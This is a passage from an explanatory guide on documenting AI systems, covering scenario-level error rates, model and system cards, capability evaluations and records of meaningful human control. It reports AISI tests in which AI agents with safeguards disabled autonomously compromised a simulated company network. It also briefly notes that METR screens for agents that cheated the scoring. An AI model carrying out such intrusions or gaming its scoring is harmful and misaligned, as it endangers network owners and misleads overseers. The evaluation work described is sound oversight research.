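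The manufacturer next divides the permitted use into scenarios. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, six street layouts and five kinds of road user already make 360 combinations. That is too many to test thoroughly, so the manufacturer has to group them. A sensible rule is to keep two situations separate if the error rate or the likely harm would differ between them. A broad scenario can hide a bad result, as when the manufacturer puts all rain into one scenario and good results from wet afternoons mask poor ones from wet nights.

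Some use scenarios begin when another one goes wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in San Francisco in which a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a street. The software that interprets the sensors misclassified the situation, and the planning software then pulled the car over, which is normally safe, when it should have stayed still. A list of scenarios that ended at contact would have missed this failure, as would separate tests of the sensors and the planner. Yang and colleagues recommend setting operational boundaries during design and then validating hardware, software and control together, both in simulation and in the real world.

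### Testing each scenario

A test needs a definition of failure. For the fleet, a missed pedestrian could be defined as a person on a crossing whom the vehicle did not detect early enough to stop. Most misses would injure nobody, because people tend to step back or the vehicle passes behind them, but avoiding injury would depend on luck each time.

An error rate is only one property worth testing. Larwood and colleagues list six questions about a machine's output, which the manufacturer could apply to pedestrian crossings as follows:

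| Property | Question for the fleet |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does a vehicle detect a pedestrian in time to stop? |
| Bias | Do the misses have a pattern, such as wheelchair users or people in dark coats? |
| Variability | Does the same approach to the same crossing give the same result each time? |
| Stability | Does a slight change, such as a camera tilted by one degree, alter the result? |
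| Uncertainty | Does the software report low confidence when spray covers the lens? |
| Robustness | As rain gets heavier, does performance decline gradually or collapse? |

Accuracy and bias are easy to confuse. Two vehicles could both miss 2% of pedestrians, with one missing them at random and the other missing nearly every child under a certain height. Larwood and colleagues therefore recommend breaking accuracy down by subgroup and comparing training and validation data with data from the place where the system will work.

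They also trace the causes and effects of each failure. Their example is an invented assistant for air traffic controllers that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. If the controller cannot understand the recommendation in the time available, the cause may be unusual data at the edge of the conditions the assistant was designed for, or an output that keeps changing in response to small changes in input. The controller may then follow advice she does not understand or, after several such episodes, stop reading the advice, and a test that counted only correct recommendations would detect neither problem.

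### Calculating the error rate

The fleet shows why each scenario needs its own error rate. Suppose its vehicles meet a pedestrian at a crossing 2,000 times a day. In the 1,900 encounters on dry days, they miss 0.01% of pedestrians. In the other 100, at night in the rain, they miss 2%, the same rate as for cyclists in the wet-night tests.

| Scenario | Crossings a day | Miss rate | Expected misses a day | Share of misses |
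|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daytime | 1,900 | 0.01% | 0.19 | 9% |
| Rain, night | 100 | 2% | 2.00 | 91% |
| All | 2,000 | 0.11% | 2.19 | 100% |

The overall miss rate is the average of the two scenarios' rates, weighted by how often each occurs: 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11%. Night rain accounts for only 5% of the crossings but about 91% of the expected misses, and the vehicles are 200 times as likely to miss a person crossing in night rain as one crossing on a dry day. A manufacturer that published only the overall rate could still truthfully claim in a brochure that the vehicles detect 99.89% of pedestrians.

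The breakdown also changes what the companies should do. Halving the miss rate on dry days would prevent about one miss every ten days, while halving it in night rain would prevent one a day. If the grocery chain kept the vehicles in the depot on wet nights, they would make 5% fewer crossings, and it could expect about one miss every five days instead of two a day.

The overall rate depends on the weather as well as the vehicles. If a wet autumn raised night-rain crossings to 400 out of 2,000, expected misses would rise to 8.16 a day and the overall rate to about 0.41%, almost four times as high, with no change to the software. An operator in a rainier city could not use the 0.11% figure, but it could combine the two separate rates with its own weather records.

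### How certain is the rate?

A test gives an estimate of the true rate, and the record should state how far off the estimate might be. If the manufacturer tested 500 crossings in night rain and counted ten misses, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3.6%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.) One miss in 50 crossings also gives an estimate of 2%, but the interval runs from well under 1% to more than 10%.

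A test with no misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent crossings without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a rough upper limit with 95% confidence. To show in this way that the miss rate is no higher than 0.01%, the manufacturer would need 30,000 crossings without a miss. The fleet would take about 16 days to make that many crossings in dry daytime conditions, at 1,900 a day, but 300 days in rain at night, at 100 a day.

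Rare scenarios are therefore often both the most dangerous and the least certain. A manufacturer can create more wet nights on a test track or in a simulator, and it can focus its testing where it knows least. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool called optstop that does this for language model tests. It continues a test while uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

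The formula assumes that the test crossings are independent and resemble the real ones. A thousand passes of the same dummy on the same track fall far short of this assumption, and a reader cannot tell this from the confidence interval. The record therefore has to describe the test as well as the result.

### Untested conditions and revisions

A useful entry for one scenario might look like this:

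| Item | Entry for night rain |
|---|---|
| Task | Approaching a marked pedestrian crossing at up to 20 km/h |
| Conditions | Dark, street lights on, up to 4 mm of rain an hour |
| Test | 500 crossings on a closed track, March 2026, software version 4.2, with a safety driver |
| Result | 10 missed pedestrians: 2% (95% interval 1% to 3.6%) |
| Not tested | Umbrellas, standing water, failed street lights, groups of pedestrians |
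| Decision | Not permitted; signed by the head of operations |
| Revise if | The software, cameras or braking system change, or anyone reports a miss in conditions listed as safe |

Listing a condition as "not tested" prevents a common misreading. If the record omits umbrellas, a depot manager may assume that they cause no trouble, when nobody knows whether they do. The safest default is to forbid operation in untested conditions, but a strict version of this rule would keep every vehicle off the street, since conditions are never exactly the same twice. Someone therefore has to judge which untested differences matter, and the record should give that person's name and reasons.

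A list of gaps can't include conditions that its writers never thought of, which is one reason to set revision triggers in advance. Some triggers are events, such as a software update, a new type of vehicle on the cycle lanes or an injury. Others are thresholds, such as a number of misses per week. With the fleet confined to dry days, the companies would expect 1.33 misses a week. A trigger set at two misses would go off by chance in about 38% of weeks, and people would soon learn to ignore it. A trigger set at five would go off by chance in only about 1% of weeks, so it would be a much better sign that something had changed, but it would also let a small deterioration go unnoticed for longer.

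An incident can also change which scenarios a company permits. Suppose some of a driverless taxi company's cars enter a freeway construction closure in one state, and one car tries to get around the patrol cars holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, but the company stops freeway rides in every state where it operates and continues rides on city streets.

In ODD terms, the company has removed freeways from the permitted conditions and kept the rest. Stopping freeway rides everywhere is a reasonable response to evidence from one state, because cars in the other states may meet the same kind of closure. The restriction is much broader than the failure, which involved a freeway closure, a rare and temporary condition. But a car may not detect a closure until it is already on the freeway, and if the company cannot reliably keep its cars away from a condition, it has to exclude the larger scenario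 that contains it.

The same company might have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. That average, taken over a huge number of ordinary miles, would be good evidence that the service prevents injuries overall. But a reader could not learn from it how the cars behave at a line of traffic cones guarded by a patrol car, just as no one could learn about wet nights from the fleet's 99.89%.

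### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, introduced the best-known format for software outside vehicles. It proposed that each trained machine-learning model come with a short document listing its intended uses and users, unsuitable uses, the data behind it, performance measures and any ethical concerns. The document's most important feature was a breakdown of results by relevant factors, such as group of people, camera or lighting, and by combinations of them.

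One example card described a model that detects smiles in photographs. It reported error rates by age and gender, separately and together, and showed that the model was especially likely to label older men as smiling when they were not. This is the same idea as the fleet's separate rate for night rain. A smile detector has one input and one output, so its card could realistically list most of the factors that matter.

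Model cards describe a single model, but people usually use it as part of a product with filters, instructions, search tools and rules about access. Developers therefore began to publish system cards, which cover the product's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published one for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers now often publish a system card when they release an advanced model. These cards can run to hundreds of pages, but they vary in completeness and accuracy.

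System cards can also include outside evidence. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, contains a summary by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) states that its observations date from 23 September and are based on access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface and some information from the company. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

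In the summary, METR also states how confident it was in its judgements. It believed the model was a substantial step above an earlier one, Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. The details of access and editing help readers decide how much weight to give these judgements. For a broader view, METR refers readers of the summary to a later report, which used much more internal information from Anthropic.

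### Why general-purpose models resist the method

A general-purpose model has no natural equivalent of an ODD. Customers use the same model to write poems, summarise contracts, plan medical appointments and find faults in software, and they invent new uses after the developer has finished testing. A developer can forbid some uses and test many others, but it cannot list them all. It often does not know in advance how common each use will be, so it cannot calculate an overall error rate like the fleet's 0.11%.

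The developer could instead report an average over a set of test tasks, but this average depends on which tasks the developer chose. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, gives results by level of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but solved none at the top level, "Elite". A single average would have hidden the failure at the top level. The model also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so testers' sense of difficulty may be a poor guide to how well the model will do.

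A model's success rate on a task depends on how people run it. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved its tests to a new scaffold and compared the same five models on both, two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better with the old one, though the difference was fairly small.

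Results also depend on how many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) testers allow an agent to use. AISI plots its results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack, against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million, and states how many runs each line is based on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. "Can complete the attack", "completes it 30% of the time" and "completes about two-thirds of the steps" would all be accurate, but readers would draw quite different conclusions from them. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller tasks "at least once" needs the same care, because one success may be enough for an attacker who can try again, while a company that wants a reliable assistant needs to know about all the failures.

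A good capability claim therefore includes these conditions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that does so. AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability, given a limit of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, so a document that quoted that figure was out of date by February.

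The purpose of the test also affects how to interpret a failure. When the fleet's manufacturer looks for missed pedestrians, every miss is solid evidence of a limit. But when a government looks for a dangerous ability, a model may fail only because the testers used the wrong prompt or stopped too early, so "did not succeed under these conditions" is a more accurate entry than "cannot".

### The conditions of a test: Zero Energy

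AISI's tests of two OpenAI models in late 2026 show how much the conditions can matter. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest AISI had used. It had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no planted way in. Both Astra models compromised Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, but an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

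Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, one of AISI's simulated networks. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it and had expected it to remain difficult for some time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

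The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but by the formula used for the fleet, a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. The runs therefore show that the model usually succeeds on this network, but they do not rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

The documented speed and cost depend on which run the record uses. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the model's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A defender might reasonably plan for the fastest attack, but the record should label it as the fastest.

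Several conditions affect what the result means:

- **Safeguards.** AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off. The result describes what the model can do, and a separate test would have to show what a member of the public could get the released product to do.
- **Defenders.** The network had automated security controls but no people watching and responding. Nobody learned whether the models could avoid detection on a live network.
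- **Size.** Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The models had fewer possible ways in, but also less to find their way through.
- **Internet access.** The models had none, which may have made their work harder.
- **Starting point.** A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

The setup error is the most instructive item on the list. The models had no login credentials, but AISI concluded that they had effectively started from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold in the network. Disclosing this keeps readers from taking the result as evidence that the models can break in from outside, when the test mainly measured what happens after the first break-in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

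OpenAI's system card of 17 November rated GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities "Critical", a rating that applies if a model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI considers that its results support the rating, particularly on the second condition. The unintended access weakens the evidence for the "end-to-end" part of that condition, but the evidence for the rest remains strong, since both models found and carried out attacks that nobody had planted, on a network built to resist them.

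An accurate entry would therefore include the test conditions as well as the headline result. A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off and no internet access, compromised one small hardened network in all 12 runs. It started with unintended access to internal systems and faced automated controls but no human defenders. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

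### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

A test that every model passes can no longer show which model is better or how far its abilities extend. METR has met this problem with its "time horizon", probably the best-known single measure of what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task, checks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

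success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks difficult enough to take a person two hours, though the agent may finish them much faster.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, and the average is useless to an operator whose work resembles the third that GPT-5 always failed.

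*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, and the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. At this pace, this length grows eightfold in a year, so tasks that are hard for the best models may be too easy a year later. METR had already warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

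Longer tasks are slow and expensive to calibrate. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The change of tasks and testing software raised METR's estimate for the unchanged GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes.

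The analysis adds further uncertainty. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A record of one model's capabilities needs that model's horizon, which is much less certain than the trend.

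The same proportional increase in a time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI.

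Abilities that call for judgement are the hardest to measure. A program can check whether code runs but can't reliably assess the value of a research plan, so the result depends on human graders, who are slow and may disagree. In one such task from METR's November account, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

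Results on tidy test tasks may also differ greatly from results at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences between the kinds of task compared probably explain some of this gap. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

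An operator can avoid part of this problem by giving a general-purpose model a narrow job. If the grocery chain uses one to answer customers' messages, it can divide them into scenarios such as late deliveries, refunds, complaints about a vehicle and questions about allergies. It can then test the model on several hundred real examples of each, using its own prompts and tools. Allergy questions might be only 1% of the messages but account for most of the danger, as night rain does for the vehicles. The chain would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the model, so its contract should require the developer to give notice before each replacement.

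## How is human control documented?

A record of human control shows who can decide what a system does, and whether they have a realistic chance to do so. For each function in each use scenario, the record's writers state who decides, what that person can see, how long they have, what they can change or stop, and what happens if they do nothing. A forum can use this information to work out whether the person named as responsible could have prevented an accident. Many of the ideas behind such records come from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners began to call for "meaningful human control" in 2013.

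### Why "a human is in the loop" is too vague

If the grocery chain wrote that "a human is in the loop" of its delivery fleet, the phrase could mean that the overseer approves every turn, that she approves only maneuvers around obstacles, or that she watches and can press a stop button. Each arrangement would lead to a different conclusion about who should be held accountable for the cyclist's injury.

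IEEE's 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* illustrates the same problem with a weapon that requests an operator's permission to fire. The scene has probably not changed if the operator agrees within a second, but civilians may have walked up to the target if the operator takes several minutes. Checking the scene again would add to the operator's work at a critical moment. The weapon could instead determine how much change cancels the permission, but then the machine would make part of the decision. The draft adds that it is often unclear whether permission to attack a target has any limit on time or ammunition.

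The fleet's overseer faces a milder version of this problem when she clears a vehicle to pass a parked van and the van's driver opens his door 20 seconds later. The record should state how many seconds a clearance lasts and whether it covers one van or the whole street.

IEEE also recommended describing autonomy separately for each function. A single label for the whole system, such as "semi-autonomous", does not show which decisions people have handed over. For example, a weapon might search for targets by itself but leave the choice of target to a person, or the reverse, and it might have separate permission to fire in self-defence. The draft uses "autonomy" only to mean handing decisions to a machine, as people do with a chess program whose moves nobody chose in advance.

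Even someone who takes part in every decision may control very little. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. An overseer who clears a vehicle whenever a green tick appears on her screen is in much the same position.

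### The contents of the record

For the fleet, part of the record for dry days might look like this:

| Function | Who decides | What they can see | Time available | What they can change or stop | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | The vehicle's software | The overseer sees the scene too late to help | 3 seconds | The overseer decides when the vehicle moves again | The vehicle brakes and stays put |
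| Passing an obstacle | The overseer | Live pictures from the front and side cameras | 60 seconds | She can allow one pass or refuse it | The vehicle waits |
| Choosing a route | The depot manager | Maps, roadworks and school hours | Until departure | Any street or time of day | The software repeats the last approved route |
| Going out in doubtful weather | The head of operations | Forecast, rain gauge and test results | One hour before a shift | Departure of the whole fleet | The vehicles stay in the depot |

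The column on what people can see needs particular care. If the overseer's display shows only what each vehicle has detected, a lane with an undetected cyclist looks the same as an empty lane. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If two situations leave identical internal records in a system, no monitor that reads only those records can always tell them apart, and adding more monitors of the same kind does not help. In their everyday example, a reader cannot tell from a bibliography entry alone whether the cited paper exists, and has to search the literature. The overseer similarly needs the raw camera images or another source that doesn't depend on the vehicle's detections.

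The last column matters because people get distracted and data links fail. Two fleets could have the same stop button, but in one the vehicles wait for permission to pass an obstacle, and in the other they pass after 20 seconds unless somebody objects. In the second fleet, a lapse of attention has the same effect as giving permission. Waiting can also be unsafe, since a vehicle waiting in a cycle lane may force cyclists into the traffic. The companies have to choose a default for each scenario and give their reasons.

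A record can also become false if somebody changes the settings. A depot manager might switch on automatic clearance during a busy afternoon, which would remove the overseer from the decision. For weapons, IEEE recommended building the human approval step into the same hardware that runs the system, so that nobody can easily remove it later. It also asked for tamper-proof storage of authorisation signals, which would help investigators after an accident. The fleet's record should at least name the people with the power to change who makes the decision.

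*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* proposes a way to write such entries for software built on generative models. It argues that engineers should write explicit requirements for human oversight, as they already do for safety, security and privacy. Analysts fill in a table that links a pattern in the system's behaviour, a human role, the gap in responsibility that arises between them, and a requirement that closes the gap. In the fleet, the pattern might be that a vehicle requests clearance to pass a van, and the human role might be the overseer. The gap is that she cannot see behind the van. The requirement might be that the vehicle creeps forward until its side camera has a clear view before requesting clearance.

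Engineers can test a requirement like this, unlike a call for "appropriate human oversight". In a user study, experts scored requirements written with this method higher on average than those written with an established method on six of seven quality measures, especially consistency and how easily the reasoning could be traced. Most participants were students, and no company has tried the method on a real project, so the study shows that the tables help people write clearer requirements, not that the resulting oversight works.

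### When people are too slow

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to make them. The 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* cites defences such as Phalanx, C-RAM, Iron Dome and NBS Mantis, which intercept incoming missiles, artillery shells or mortar rounds. Once operators activate one of these systems, it detects, evaluates and responds to a threat within seconds. IEEE concluded that the operators then find it extremely difficult to exercise meaningful control, other than by deciding when to switch the system off. The US Department of Defense calls this supervised autonomy, because people must watch the system constantly and be ready to shut it down if it selects a wrong target or the situation changes.

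An accurate record would therefore name the commander who activated the system, the rules that person set for it and the conditions under which the operators must switch it off. It would also state that the system goes on firing if the operators do nothing, rather than list them as approving each shot. Switching the system off may prevent a second mistake, but usually happens too late to prevent the first. Horowitz and Scharre cite the early phase of the Iraq War in 2003, when the US Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

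The fleet has a similar problem whenever a pedestrian steps into the road. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h has to start braking within 3 seconds. The companies time the overseer and get these results:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The camera picture reaches the control room | 0.5 |
| The overseer notices the warning | 1.5 |
| She understands the picture | 2.5 |
| She presses the stop button | 1.0 |
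| The command reaches the brakes | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.0 |

The overseer's command arrives 3 seconds late, and by then the vehicle has travelled about 17 metres. A perfect data link would save only 1 second, so she would still be too slow. The record must therefore name an automatic stop as the safeguard, include test results for that stop, and not count the overseer as a backup. Her job starts after the vehicle has stopped, when she can keep it still, look at the scene and call for help. Li and colleagues recommend this division of work generally, with automatic safeguards wherever the consequences would occur before a person could respond.

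The companies could restore her control over the decision by slowing the vehicles down. A vehicle that covers a given distance in 3 seconds at 20 km/h takes 6 seconds at 10 km/h. But if 6 seconds is her typical time, she will often take longer. The record should give a time that she stays within on, say, 95% of occasions, and the companies should use that figure to set the speed.

### When people are too busy

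An overseer who is fast enough for one vehicle may not have time for ten. Suppose 10 of the fleet's 12 vehicles are on the road, each raises 12 alerts an hour, and each alert takes her 30 seconds. The alerts then take 10 × 12 × 30 = 3,600 seconds, the whole hour, which leaves her no time to take a break, answer a call from the police or look at a vehicle that has not raised an alert. With all 12 vehicles out, the alerts would require 72 minutes of work every hour, and at least 24 of the 144 would go unanswered.

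Even a smaller fleet causes delays, because alerts do not arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 30 seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before she can start on one:

average wait = *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

Here *s* is the 30 seconds an alert takes and *ρ* is the share of her time that alerts fill.

| Vehicles | Share of time on alerts | Average wait |
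|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 9 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 10 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

According to the record, she has 60 seconds to decide about an obstacle. With five vehicles, the average alert takes 45 seconds, including the wait, so she would usually decide in time, but with eight it takes 90 seconds and she usually would not. Five vehicles also leave her half of each hour to look for things the vehicles have missed, since they send no alerts about those.

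The grocery chain could hire a second overseer, or the manufacturer could make the vehicles raise fewer alerts. Fewer alerts would help only if the eliminated ones were false alarms, so the record would also have to include how many real hazards now pass without a warning. Whichever remedy the companies choose, they should document the maximum number of vehicles per overseer and the measurements that support it.

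### Meaningful human control in the weapons debate

The calculations test whether a person has enough time, but not whether her part in the decision amounts to control. Writing for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Horowitz and Scharre trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The concept became a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014.

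Article 36 set out three requirements. The operator and those who plan an attack need adequate information about the target area, the objective and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, asked for more in 2014. It said the commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, take an active part in the decision with enough time to deliberate, and have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

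Horowitz and Scharre object that people have used weapons without full awareness of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a stone once it is in the air. A standard that most weapons have always failed cannot explain what is new about autonomous ones. They propose three conditions that they think existing practice can meet:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
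- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful
- the designers have built and tested the weapon, and somebody has trained the operators, so that they can control its use effectively

The objection is a good one against demanding perfect knowledge, but it is weaker against demanding a way to abort. A stone lands within seconds and hits one thing, whereas a weapon that searches for targets over several hours can meet situations nobody foresaw at launch. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warn that a malfunctioning weapon of this kind could attack many wrong targets. The longer a system acts alone, the stronger the case for a stop command. This also applies to the delivery vehicles, which work all day and already have a data link.

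Participants in the debate also disagreed about what the phrase "meaningful human control" was for. Some saw it as a design principle that helps people obey the existing laws of war. Others wanted a new legal rule, under which a weapon could be illegal even if it met every other requirement. Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between these views, but say that any useful definition must deal with accountability, moral responsibility and the danger that people lose control of a malfunctioning weapon.

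### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more precisely, in a way that also applies outside war. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and moral responsibility. On their account, people have meaningful control over a system only if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains both.

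Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature but not humidity because its mercury rises and falls only with temperature. If the delivery vehicles slow down outside a school only because the road is narrow there, they do not track the safety of children and will drive past another school on a wide road at full speed. The manufacturer could check this by testing the vehicles on the same street with and without children present, and on wide and narrow streets near schools.

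The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects. A supervisor of an automated vehicle who did not know the traffic rules would lack this understanding. So would the fleet's overseer if nobody had told her that spray on the lens can hide a cyclist.

A fleet could meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition if its vehicles responded well to children, cyclists and ambulances but nobody at either company understood why. The reverse would happen if an expert overseer perfectly understood a vehicle that ignored all three. Tracing is easier to document, because the companies can record a person's name, training and test results. Evidence of tracking has to come from how the system behaves when the relevant reasons change.

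Neither condition requires a person to operate the system while it runs. A passenger who tells a driverless taxi where to go may have less control over how it behaves around pedestrians than an engineer who finished work on it a year earlier. This makes the theory useful for fast systems such as missile interceptors, but also hard to apply, because designers still have to decide whose reasons count and how much understanding is enough.

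### Four properties that designers can build

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a multidisciplinary group at Delft University of Technology, tried to make the two conditions usable for designers. They identified four properties and illustrated them with an automated car and software that scores video job interviews.

| Property | Possible entry for the fleet |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits on where and how it operates, and keeps to them | No deliveries past schools when children arrive or leave, although the vehicles can drive there |
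| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | After a clearance expires, both the screen and the vehicle show that the overseer must decide again |
| Responsible people have the ability and authority to control the system | The overseer can stop any vehicle and is responsible for no more than five |
| Explicit links connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who know their responsibility | A named manager approved the speed limit and signed the reasons |

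An ordinary operational design domain (ODD) describes what a system can do, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits on what it ought to do. For example, a person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought to use it for nails. Moral reasons may conflict. The same car might improve safety, shorten journeys and give older people more independence, but no single setting will serve all three equally well. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral limits will stay blurred, and want people rather than software to decide when to depart from them.

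Compatible pictures of who is in control prevent a particularly dangerous misunderstanding, in which a driver believes the car is in control while its software is set to leave action to the driver, so neither acts. In hiring, applicants and the employer may understand "teamwork" differently from each other and from the definition built into the software. A record can reduce such confusion by stating how each party learns who is in charge.

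The property of ability and authority comes with a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Assigning one overseer to ten busy vehicles breaks this rule, because she has the authority to stop any of them and the companies hold her responsible for all of them, but she can attend to only some. A manager who signs off the interview software's recommendations without assessing any applicant has the authority to hire but makes little use of it.

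Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and after an event, others should be able to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want organisations to log all relevant human decisions about design, use and policy. They acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which one person with the right understanding might satisfy. The stricter version suits accountability better because a forum has to identify the people responsible before it can question them.

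### Control before and after operation

Much of the control over a system lies with people who never touch it. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, calls this distal control, as opposed to the proximal control of people close to the operation. He reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare and derived nine principles. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions themselves. The others ask designers to:

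- distinguish distal from proximal control
- consider the whole system, including the organisations around it
- use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them
- let people update the system and their own skills
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
- make the roles of person and machine clear
- build in redundancy

In the fleet, the overseer has proximal control even from a distant room, because her commands reach the vehicles directly. The engineers who set the braking threshold have distal control, as does the road authority, which can suspend the permit. Calvert also distinguishes two ways of improving control. People far from the operation can deliberately change a design, a rule or a training course, while an overseer gradually learns from experience. A record of the control room alone would leave out most of these people.

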